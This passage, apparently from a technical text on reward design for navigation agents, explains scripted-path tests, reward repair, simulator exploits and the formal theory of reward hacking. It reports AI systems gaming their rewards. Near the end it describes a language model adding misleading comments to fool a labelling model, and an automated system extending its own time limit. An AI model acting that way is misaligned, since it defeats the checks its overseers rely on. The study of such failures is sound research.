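2. Run the script in the training environment and calculate its return with the training reward, discount factor and ending rules.
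3. Calculate the trained agent's return from the same starts in the same way.

If an agent that fails to arrive earns more than the script, the reward is at fault, because it ranks a failure above a success. If the agent earns less, the search is at fault, because training missed a better policy. The table shows this test for two agents that start at S and have 100 moves. Under reward A the agent paces at (−2,0), and under reward B it stops there.

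| Reward | γ | Script | Trained agent | At fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 19 | 52 | Reward |
| A | 0.99 | 17.4 | 33.5 | Reward |
| A | 0.9 | 7.9 | 6.5 | Search |
| B | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.74 | Search |

Whether pacing earns more than going to the goal depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.9, going to the goal earns more because most of the pacing rewards come too late to count for much. Pacing begins to earn more at a γ between 0.95 and 0.96. A designer who adds up undiscounted rewards from an agent trained at 0.9 would wrongly blame the reward function, when the agent had failed to learn the better policy.

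One limit of the test is that the reward may still be faulty even when the result points to a search failure. For example, an agent that stops at (−2,0) under reward A earns 4, less than the script's 19, but a better search would find the pacing. The designer should therefore script some failures too, such as standing still, pacing, hovering and crashing immediately. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* did this for the humanoid. One script made it hop while facing backwards and another made it rock in place, and both earned about as much as the high-scoring trained policies. Because the scripts involved no training, the fault had to be in the reward.

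A script that takes a poor route to the goal can make a sound reward look faulty. In the earlier crash example with a goal bonus of 50, crashing at once earns −11 and the 14-move detour earns 36. A script that takes 70 moves to arrive earns −20, so crashing would look like the better policy. The script should follow the highest-earning route to the goal that the designer can find.

Simple rules don't always produce a good route. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, compared a trained indoor robot with a script that had a map of the building. The script headed straight for the goal and, when it met an obstacle, followed its edge in the shorter direction. It never got stuck or collided, but its SPL was 0.46, compared with 0.59 for the trained agent. In episodes longer than 10 m, the script scored 0.05 and the trained agent 0.23. On the small map, an agent following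 the same rule enters the pocket and takes 18 moves instead of 12.

The agent may also be unable to do what the script does. Suppose it sees only a 7×7 patch centred on itself. At (−5,0), the shortest path turns up or down, but the agent can't yet see the end wall, so it can't know that the corridor ahead is closed. It first sees the whole wall from (−4,0). A fair script for this agent walks there, turns back and arrives in 14 moves. With a camera instead of a patch, the gap between a fair script and the shortest path can be much larger, and a car may be physically unable to follow a path with sideways steps. One way to check is to train the same network to imitate the script. If it can't, the agent probably needs better inputs, more memory or a different script before anyone changes the reward.

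### Ranking whole runs

A related check compares the reward's ranking of several runs with a person's. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this into a measure of how well a reward matches someone's preferences, and warns that the result is unreliable if the person's stated preferences differ from their real ones. CARD, an automated system covered in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, uses a simpler version. Before training an agent on a new reward, it checks whether that reward ranks successful runs from earlier rounds above failed ones.

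Four possible runs on the small map are the direct route, the 18-move route through the pocket, stopping at (−2,0), and pacing there. Most people would rank the direct route first, the longer route second and both failures below them. That gives five pairs to check, excluding the comparison between the two failures. Without discounting, reward A gives the runs 19, 22, 4 and 52 respectively, so it ranks only two of the five pairs correctly. It ranks the longer route above the direct one because walking into the pocket earns extra approach bonuses.

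Reward B with γ = 0.99 gets all five right, although an agent trained with it can still get stuck. The ranking check can therefore catch a faulty reward before training, but it can't predict whether the search will fail.

### From symptoms to first repairs

Because either failure can cause the same behaviour, the table gives a first repair for each result of the scripted-path test.

| Behaviour | If the agent earns more than the script | If it earns less |
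|---|---|---|
| Circling or pacing | Moving away costs less than moving closer earns: use a potential difference | The agent may not know which way to go: improve its inputs or memory |
| Hovering beside the goal | The goal bonus is too small for this γ: raise it, or replace a level reward with potential-based shaping | The agent has rarely finished an episode: start some episodes next to the goal |
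| Crashing early | A crash ends the time cost too cheaply: lower the time cost or raise the crash penalty | The agent has never found the goal: start near it and work outwards |
| Spinning in place | Turning earns reward: remove that term | Early attempts cost more in collisions than they earn: start with a smaller penalty and raise it later |
| Stopping behind a wall | The detour costs too much under this γ: raise γ or the goal bonus, or use potential-based shaping | The local minimum is too deep: use geodesic distance or a training method that escapes it |

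These are starting points. A larger crash penalty may stop early crashes but make the agent spin, so the scripted runs should be compared again after each change.

### Agents that exploit the simulator

Some agents pass all these checks in simulation and fail on a real robot. Kadian and colleagues tested this with agents that had learned in the Habitat simulator to stop within 0.2 m of a given point. They scanned a 6.5 by 10 m laboratory room and built a virtual copy. Then they ran nine trained agents on the same routes in both rooms, with three obstacle arrangements, five routes per arrangement and three trials per route, or 810 runs in total. The 405 runs on the real robot took about 40 hours.

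Nearly all the agents had success rates close to 100% in the simulator, but their results on the robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.18 for success rate and 0.603 for SPL. Nine of the 36 pairs of agents changed order by SPL between the simulator and the robot.

A major cause was sliding along walls, which Morad and colleagues also described. The simulated agents slid round corners, while the real robot's bump sensors stopped it on contact. Sliding also distorted SPL. The simulator measured each step as a straight line from start to end, even when that line ran through a wall, so some paths appeared shorter than the shortest legal one.

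Kadian and colleagues then turned off sliding in the virtual room and tested the same agents again. The correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL, and only five pairs changed order. Neither setting had motor noise, so sliding accounts for the difference. These correlations may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose this setting from 22 combinations for its high correlation on these same nine agents in this one room.

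Training with sliding did not always make agents perform worse on the real robot. Among agents that used only a colour camera, the one trained with sliding had an SPL of 0.61 on the robot, while two trained without it had 0.33 and 0.44. Those two also trained with motor noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding. Sliding had a clearer effect during testing. In a larger set of scanned buildings, an agent with a depth camera that had trained with sliding scored an SPL of 0.66 with sliding on and 0.35 with it off.

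Running the scripted-path test on successful agents too can reveal such an exploit. An agent that reaches the goal and earns clearly more reward than the best legal route has probably found a shortcut in the simulator. A high collision count is another sign.

Sliding was still inflating results six years later. It is on by default in Habitat, and Monaci and colleagues found that at least one published system had kept it on. They retrained a version of that system with a reward of 10 for success, a reward for geodesic progress and a penalty of 0.01 per step. It succeeded in 83.6% of episodes with sliding on in both training and testing, and in 31.7% with sliding off in both.

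The agent trained with sliding did better, reaching 54.6% when tested without it, and further training without sliding raised this to 65.7%. It typically failed by getting stuck against an obstacle far from the goal until time ran out. The agent that never had sliding usually stopped too early. Monaci and colleagues suggest that it got stuck so often in training that it rarely saw the goal and never learned to recognise it. An agent whose vision network had already been trained to compare camera positions did not benefit from starting with sliding. It reached 79.6% that way and 81.7% when it trained without sliding throughout. Unrealistic physics may be useful early in training, as long as the final training and all the tests use realistic contact.

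### Repair by trial and error

Once the test shows that the reward is at fault, most designers change a number, retrain and look again. When Knox and colleagues found this practice among designers of driving rewards, they knew of no research on its consequences. Booth, Knox and colleagues later studied it in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

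They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, an hour to design a reward for a small grid game. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

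Booth and colleagues checked the final rewards with value iteration, described earlier. For each placement of food and water, they compared the best policy under the participant's reward with the best policy under the true score. Of the 30 rewards, 25 were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 of those were also valid when the two were in opposite corners. So 53% of participants submitted a reward that failed on some maps.

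The usual mistake, made by 83% of participants, was to rank the states by how good they seemed and reward each one accordingly. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Under these rewards, the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. Rewarding an agent on every step for being near the goal is the same mistake. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up over time.

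The study also looked for *overfitting*, where a reward suits one learning algorithm or setting but works badly with others. Booth and colleagues tested each participant's rewards with three standard algorithms. They counted a final reward as overfitted if a reward the participant had tried and dropped did much better with at least one of the algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final one was valid in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had overfitted. In one case, the dropped reward kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per episode during training with one algorithm, while the final reward kept it fed for only 0.2.

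The threshold for "much better" was an average of four fed steps per episode, so some of the 15 cases may be mild. Booth and colleagues also left out the participants' own algorithm settings, so the figure shows only how poorly the rewards transferred to other settings. Transfer was also poor in a larger experiment without participants, in which the researchers trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards for this game, once with γ = 0.99 and once with γ = 0.8. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.07, so how well a reward worked at one discount factor barely predicted how well it worked at the other.

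Shaping wasn't necessary in this game, because every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone, yet 97% of participants shaped their rewards. A designer who has never tried the sparse reward on a small map may be repairing shaping terms that the task doesn't need.

### Repair from preferences

Another approach keeps the designer's formula and learns a correction from people's judgments of whole runs. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call their version Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). The repaired reward is

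r(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

where r is the original reward and g is a neural network that assigns a correction to each move. The method also needs a *reference policy*, which doesn't have to be good but should behave differently from an agent that exploits the reward. Each round has four steps:

1. Train an agent on the current reward. In the first round, g is 0.
2. Run the trained agent and the reference policy k times each.
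3. Pair every run of one with every run of the other, and ask which run in each of the k² pairs is better.
4. Fit g to all the answers so far, and start again.

The fit assumes that people prefer run 1 to run 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)), where R₁ and R₂ are the repaired returns. It adjusts g to make the observed answers likely, with two penalties on large corrections. One applies to both runs in any pair that the original reward ranked correctly. The other applies only to the better run in any pair that it ranked wrongly, so lowering the reward for the worse run fixes the ranking with the smallest penalty. This suits reward hacking, where the original reward is usually too high for bad behavior. The penalties weaken as evidence accumulates, so g can also raise rewards that are too low.

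On the small map with reward A, the pacing agent earns 52 and a reference script that walks to the goal earns 19, although anyone who wants the agent to reach the goal would prefer the script. A correction of −1 for the move from (−3,0) to (−2,0) is enough to rank the script higher. The pacing run makes that move 49 times, so its total falls to 3, while the script never makes it and still earns 19. But an agent can still earn 51 by pacing between (−4,0) and (−3,0). The network might extend the correction to neighbouring moves, and if it doesn't, the next round should reveal the new loop.

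Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR in four simulations, each with a reward known to invite hacking:

- A controller of pandemic restrictions kept lockdowns strict even when infections were low, because the reward left out their political cost.
- An insulin controller saved money at the expense of the patient's health.
- Self-driving cars blocked a motorway on-ramp to keep the average speed high.
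- A robot on a grid stood at a sprinkler that made all the tomatoes look watered, instead of watering them.

None of these is navigation with a distance reward. The tomato grid comes closest, since the robot has to visit certain cells.

The comparison included five other methods. One learned a reward entirely from preferences, and another learned a correction from preferences but compared only the agent's own runs. The other three kept the agent's behaviour close to the reference policy, using the original reward, a learned one or a corrected one. An agent trained on the true reward served as an upper benchmark. The preferences came from a program that noisily favoured the run with the higher true return, not from people. Each round used 361 preferences for the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 for the insulin task and 6,241 for the pandemic task.

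After two rounds, PBRR performed much better than every other method in three simulations and as well as the best in the traffic simulation. By the end, it matched or beat every other method and outperformed the reference policy in all four simulations. Each average comes from only three runs. In the insulin task, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so even a repaired reward may have faults that only a more thorough search will find.

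Two of the other methods failed in ways that are also common in navigation. The method that learned a reward from scratch learned to reward being on a tomato cell, because better runs visited more tomatoes. After 1,800 preferences, its agent stayed on one such cell. The method that compared only the agent's own runs had data on almost nothing except trips to the sprinkler, so it never learned the value of the rest of the grid. PBRR avoided this second failure because the reference policy went elsewhere. In navigation, the script from the scripted-path test could serve as the reference policy.

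Human judges could supply this many preferences without comparing every pair separately. The 361 pairs in one round come from only 38 runs, so a person with consistent preferences could rank those runs once and use the ranking to answer every pair. In many navigation tasks, a program could rank the runs using arrivals, collisions and path lengths.

### Patching or rewriting

Patching the reward makes sense when the fault is in one place, such as a crash penalty that is too small, a term with the wrong sign or a bonus that the agent can collect twice. PBRR similarly relies on the idea that correcting the reward for a few moves may be enough. If the simulator allows something impossible, as with sliding, the patch belongs in the simulator. A new penalty for touching walls would discourage sliding, but it would also discourage the agent from using doorways.

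If the form of the reward is wrong, rewriting it is usually better than patching it. Under reward A, any two neighbouring cells at different distances from the goal form a loop that earns reward, and fixing these loops one at a time could take many rounds. Subtracting 1 for every move away from the goal removes the undiscounted gain from all of them at once. Automated systems seem to have trouble making such changes. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, later rounds of revision brought diminishing returns, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the language model mainly adjusted the weights.

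The designer should then repeat the scripted comparisons on several maps, including some that look easy. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that searches for environments likely to expose faults in a reward. The method worked better than choosing environments at random or choosing the hardest ones. In one useful case, the reward led a self-driving car to crash on a nearly empty road with two other cars.

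After the designer changes the reward, the agent should usually start training from scratch. Suppose the designer repairs reward A by subtracting 1 for each move away from the goal. Without discounting, walking to (−2,0) and staying there now earns 4, while reaching the goal earns 16, so the reward is sound. But an agent that learned to pace back and forth under the old reward starts in the pocket's local minimum, and has to lose 6 before it earns anything by leaving.

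## What the literature on specification gaming adds

Scripted comparisons catch only the failures that the designer thought to script. Researchers have also collected failures that surprised designers, most of them outside navigation, and have tried to work out in general which rewards allow such failures.

### Collections of surprising cases

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to walk quickly, scoring each one by the horizontal speed of its centre of mass. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid structures that fell over. A pole two metres tall moves its centre of mass a metre forward by toppling, so a robot could also earn a progress reward by falling over if the reward is measured from the middle of its body.

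This story appears in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), which calls itself the first published collection of such anecdotes. Lehman, co-author of the earlier *Abandoning Objectives*, and many colleagues gathered the stories from researchers in artificial life and evolutionary computation, and describe the collection as fact-checked. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) drew on a longer list that also covers reinforcement learning. That list had around 60 entries at the time, taken from older lists and contributions by other researchers. The article doesn't describe any checking of the entries.

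In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) tell fewer stories in more detail. They posted a call on social media and in their own networks, and wrote to people who had told them such stories before. Of their 26 cases, 16 are new accounts from the scientists involved. The other ten come from papers, interviews and blog posts, and for some of these they asked the original researchers for more detail. Lehman and Krakovna are co-authors, so the three collections are not independent.

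A first-hand account is good evidence that a behaviour occurred, but these collections can't show how often it occurs. The call was for stories in which an AI system surprised its creators. An agent getting stuck at a wall is not surprising, so the collections can't be used to test Irpan's impression that poor local optima are much more common than reward hacking. They also omit the number of training runs in which nothing odd happened, so the 26 cases could have come from a thousand runs or ten million. Many cases, however, never reach a collection, because researchers usually fix the bug and carry on.

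*Your AIs don't do what you want this is really bad*, a post about AI agents, reports a larger collection of over three thousand examples of reward hacking, but here too, calculating a rate would require the number of tasks the agents attempted. A designer can still use the collections to choose failures to script.

### The boat that never finished the race

The best-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would reflect a good race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

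The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its score was still 20% higher on average than that of human players, and higher than a boat can get by completing the course normally. Like the scripted-path test, the comparison with a completed course shows that the fault is in the reward, because circling scores higher than racing. Some other policy may score higher still.

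The CoastRunners score has the same weakness as the one-sided bonus that sent the bicycle round in circles. Both reward the agent for covering part of a route and subtract nothing when it returns to where it was. Krakovna and colleagues treat the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based. If the score had measured how much the boat reduced its remaining distance along the course, a full circle would have earned nothing, leaving aside the small effect of discounting.

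A designer can find a loop in a distance reward by doing arithmetic on the formula. In CoastRunners, the value of the loop also depends on the layout of the targets and how soon they reappear. Suppose each target is worth 1 point, a racing boat hits 30 targets before finishing, and the loop hits three every ten seconds. These numbers are invented, because the post gives no raw scores. After 100 seconds, the loop has earned more than the race. If the targets took twice as long to reappear, this would take about 200 seconds, and if they never reappeared, the loop would earn only 3 points. Dharna and colleagues similarly conclude that analysing the reward function alone isn't enough.

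Later accounts of even a well-documented case can differ slightly from the original. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game, but OpenAI introduced it as an example from experiments with its Universe training software and didn't mention Atari.

### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

Dharna and colleagues sort their reward-hacking cases by whether the flaw is in the reward or the environment. In the first kind, the reward reinforces unwanted behaviour, and the agent earns it within the rules. In the second, the reward is reasonable, but a bug or a missing constraint in the environment lets the agent bypass the task.

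In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a team of agents fights battles in a strategy game. Its designers rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some of these shields regenerate, so the agents learned to let them recover and then shoot them down again instead of destroying the unit. Subtracting reward for every shield point the enemy regained would cancel the gain. A distance-based reward has the same flaw if it rewards an agent for moving closer to the goal but doesn't penalize it for moving away.

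In experiments without this extra reward, the agents exploited a flaw in the environment by running out of the area where the simulator let them control their units. The game's own computer player then took over and played well enough to raise their reward. The designers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary. Dharna and colleagues note that if the designers had instead penalised the agents for leaving, the case would have counted as a flawed reward. The classification therefore depends partly on which repair the designer chooses.

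The table applies the division to the navigation failures from earlier sections.

| Failure | Flaw | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Circling to collect a one-sided progress bonus | Reward | Subtract as much for moving away |
| Hovering beside the goal | Reward | Raise the goal bonus or use potential-based shaping |
| Crashing to escape a time cost | Reward or ending rule | Raise the crash penalty, or let the episode continue |
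| Sliding along walls | Environment | Stop the robot on contact |
| Stopping at (−2,0) under reward B | Neither | Change the distance measure or the training method |

Exploration bonuses, which can help an agent out of a dead end, can also be flawed. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red* and rewarded it for each screen image that differed enough from those it had already seen. The bonus soon got the agent out of the starting room, but the agent then stayed at a spot in the first town where animated water, flowers and passing characters kept producing new images. Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold for what counted as new. A robot rewarded for new camera images could get stuck at a window overlooking a busy street for the same reason.

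### A formal definition of a hackable reward

The first formal definition of reward hacking comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare the true reward with a *proxy*, the reward on which the agent actually trains. Let J_true(π) and J_proxy(π) be the average return of a policy π under each. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

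J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. The two rewards are unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite order.

Suppose the agent starts at (−2,0) on the small map, with a limit of 20 moves and no discounting. The proxy reward is −d′ per move, and the true reward is 1 for arriving.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
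|---|---|---|
| Stay at (−2,0) | −40 | 0 |
| Take the detour to the goal | −61 | 1 |

The proxy ranks staying in the pocket above reaching the goal, so the rewards are hackable. This also affects agents that start outside the pocket. From S, walking to (−2,0) and staying there earns −46 under the proxy, while the shortest route to the goal earns −54.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

In their main theorem, Skalse and colleagues consider all policies, including those that choose actions at random. They prove that a nontrivial proxy is unhackable on this set only if it ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward. A trivial proxy, which gives every policy the same return, is also unhackable, but an agent can't learn anything from it.

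A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later actions discounted. Its return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. The counts make each policy a point in space, and each reward defines a direction in which the return rises. If the return rises to the north under one reward and to the north-east under another, a step mostly west and slightly north raises the first return and lowers the second. When the policies fill a region, even a tiny one, there is room for such a step, so the only safe proxy, apart from a trivial one, is one that points in the same direction as the true reward.

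Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds when restricted to nearly optimal policies or to nearly deterministic ones, because each of these sets also fills a region. It doesn't hold for a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic ones, because the points have gaps between them. One can then always find a proxy that ranks some policies differently without reversing any pair.

One of their examples is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms.

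The paper's abstract states that two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, but the theorem also allows pairs that rank all policies in the same order. Adding potential-based shaping to a reward produces such a pair, under the conditions of the invariance theorem.

On the small map, Reward B is unhackable if the policy set contains only deterministic policies, but hackable once it includes random ones. From a given start, every deterministic policy either reaches the goal and earns 1 or fails and earns −1 or less, so Reward B never ranks a failure above an arrival. But a random policy that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends at the outer corner (−5,3) earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−8) = −3.5 on average. A policy that always stops at (−2,0) earns more, −2, although it never reaches the goal. Reaching the goal every time still earns the most, but this reversed ranking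 is the obstacle that kept training in the pocket earlier.

### What the theorem leaves out

Skalse and colleagues warn that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem establishes that the proxy reward ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, but it doesn't predict whether training will move the agent from the better policy to the worse one, or how much true return the agent would lose.

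Some badly ranked pairs hardly matter. With a limit of 100 moves instead of 20, staying at (−2,0) earns −200 under the proxy and the detour still earns −61, so the proxy now ranks these two correctly. But the rewards are still hackable, because an agent could take the detour, stop at (−4,3) to bump into the wall 86 times, and reach the goal on its last move. It would earn −663, much less than the agent that never left the pocket, even though it reaches the goal. A designer has little reason to worry about this pair, since training on the proxy is unlikely to produce such a slow arrival. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict for this reason. They suggest that later work could ignore small losses of true return, or consider how likely training is to reach each policy.

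Because the definition is so strict, the label "hackable" also does little to separate good navigation rewards from bad ones. On a finite grid, Song's geodesic reward would be hackable with respect to success, yet the agent trained on it nearly always reached the goal. An unhackable reward can also be hard to learn from. Some agents trained with potential-based shaping never found the opening in the wall.

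### Capability and faulty rewards

Whether hacking occurs has to be tested, and it depends partly on how capable the agent is. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards, trained agents on them and measured the true reward separately. They mainly varied the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, but also varied training time, the precision of the agents' actions and the quality of their observations.

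Larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell suddenly at some network size. In one traffic task, cars had to merge onto a motorway from a side road. The true reward depended on commuting time, but the proxy used average speed. Small networks let the cars merge, while larger ones stopped them on the side road.

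When the reward is the average speed of all cars, stopping a merging car can earn a higher reward than letting it in. In an invented example, if ten cars on the motorway slow down to let one in, all eleven might travel at 25 metres per second. If the merging car stops instead, the other ten can travel at 30, and the average over all eleven rises to 27.3, even though the stopped car never reaches its destination.

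The sudden drops are the most important result for someone designing a reward, because a reward that looks fine in a test with a small network can fail when a larger network finds a different strategy. Pan and colleagues therefore suggest comparing new agents with a trusted policy of moderate quality, much as the scripted-path test compares an agent with a script.

More capability didn't always do harm. In *Riverraid*, the true reward was the game's score, but one proxy rewarded the agent for keeping its plane in the air while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks steered better and survived longer, which also raised the score. But some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level.

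The five-in-nine figure doesn't apply to rewards in general, because the researchers deliberately wrote faulty proxies. It also seems to depend on what they varied. They list no drop in true reward for a *Riverraid* proxy that penalised jerky movement too lightly, but longer training eventually lowered true reward in what appears to be the same task.

### Evidence since 2022

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' repair experiments in 2025 reproduced the pandemic and traffic failures, but did not test whether larger networks made them worse.

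An agent trained to play the dungeon game *NetHack* provides some support for the link with capability. Martin Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained it to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down, using a reward model built from a language model's judgments of progress. It recorded success in 40% of attempts, far more than earlier methods. But the researchers found that it was staying on the first level and eating a yellow mould that causes hallucinations. Hallucination makes monsters appear to change shape at random, and an attempt counted as a success if the agent reached a monster that looked like the Oracle. Earlier agents had not found this trick, and the researchers suspect that theirs did because it explored more effectively. This is a single case, without the controlled comparison that Pan and colleagues made.

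In a *Minecraft* experiment, by contrast, more skill at the intended task seems to have protected an agent from a loophole. Bowen Baker and colleagues (2022) first trained agents to imitate videos of human players and then rewarded them for obtaining items. A glitch made an item appear in the inventory without the agent crafting it. The agent got the reward but couldn't use the item to make anything else. An agent that had imitated a broad range of play got stuck exploiting the glitch. One that had concentrated on the first minutes of the game went on to earn the larger rewards that depend on real items. The researchers suspect that it kept progressing because it knew the basic crafting steps better.

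The two results are consistent if we consider whether the loophole or the task earns more reward, as with rewards A and B on the small map. None of these later experiments repeats the comparison of network sizes on a navigation task with a distance reward, so it remains unknown how large an agent's network must be to find a given loop.

### The same failures in foundation models

Foundation models are large models trained on broad data, such as the language models behind chatbots. Dharna and colleagues claim that these models have not solved specification gaming and that their abilities can "supercharge" it, even though learning from so much human writing might be expected to teach them what a designer means.

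In one example, a language model had to write programming puzzles that required many different skills, and a second model labelled the skills. The first model added comments listing skills that the code didn't use, and the second included them in its labels. The researchers fixed this by giving the second model only the code. In another example, an automated system for running experiments hit its time limit and edited its own program to extend the limit instead of making the code faster, as its designers wanted.

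These cases show that foundation models can exploit flaws in both rewards and environments. Supporting the claim that these models make the problem worse requires a comparison with other systems on the same tasks, which a collection of anecdotes can't provide.

### Does stopping in a local minimum count?

Researchers disagree about whether an agent that stops at (−2,0) under reward B is gaming its specification. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behavior that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, and they attribute it to a misspecified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". This agent earns −2 when it could earn 1, so it hasn't done well even by the literal objective, and a better algorithm would reach the goal with the same reward. Irpan's definition also excludes this agent, because it counts something as reward hacking only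 if it earns more than the intended solution.

The argument for using the term more broadly is that a designer chooses a reward for a particular learner. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) calls a reward misspecified when the policy the agent identifies for it doesn't meet the user's expectations, which can happen because the user has mistaken beliefs about the agent. A designer who uses straight-line distance because they are sure PPO will find a way around the wall holds such a belief. Krakovna and colleagues themselves count auxiliary rewards and the training environment as part of the task specification, which would include a distance term that leads training into a pocket. The calculation for reward B also supports the broader use, because with the distance term an agent that never succeeds scores higher than one that succeeds half the time, which would not happen with a sparse reward.

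Both sides can be right, because *Expectation Alignment* defines misspecification, not gaming. Straight-line distance can be a bad choice of reward for PPO on this map even though an agent that stops at the local minimum hasn't exploited anything. Calling both failures "gaming" would hide a practical difference, since better optimisation helps the agent under reward B but makes the failure worse under reward A.

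The harder cases are agents, such as the *Minecraft* agent, that use a real loophole but would have earned more by doing the task. Pan and colleagues also use the term reward hacking for some Atari agents that repeatedly loop along a suboptimal path to collect a small reward. On the small map, the equivalent is reward A with γ = 0.9, where going to the goal earns slightly more than pacing. By Irpan's definition this is a failed search, and a better algorithm would fix it. But pacing still earns reward, and it would be the better policy at a higher γ. The designer should therefore remove the loop even if the agent could be trained to ignore it.
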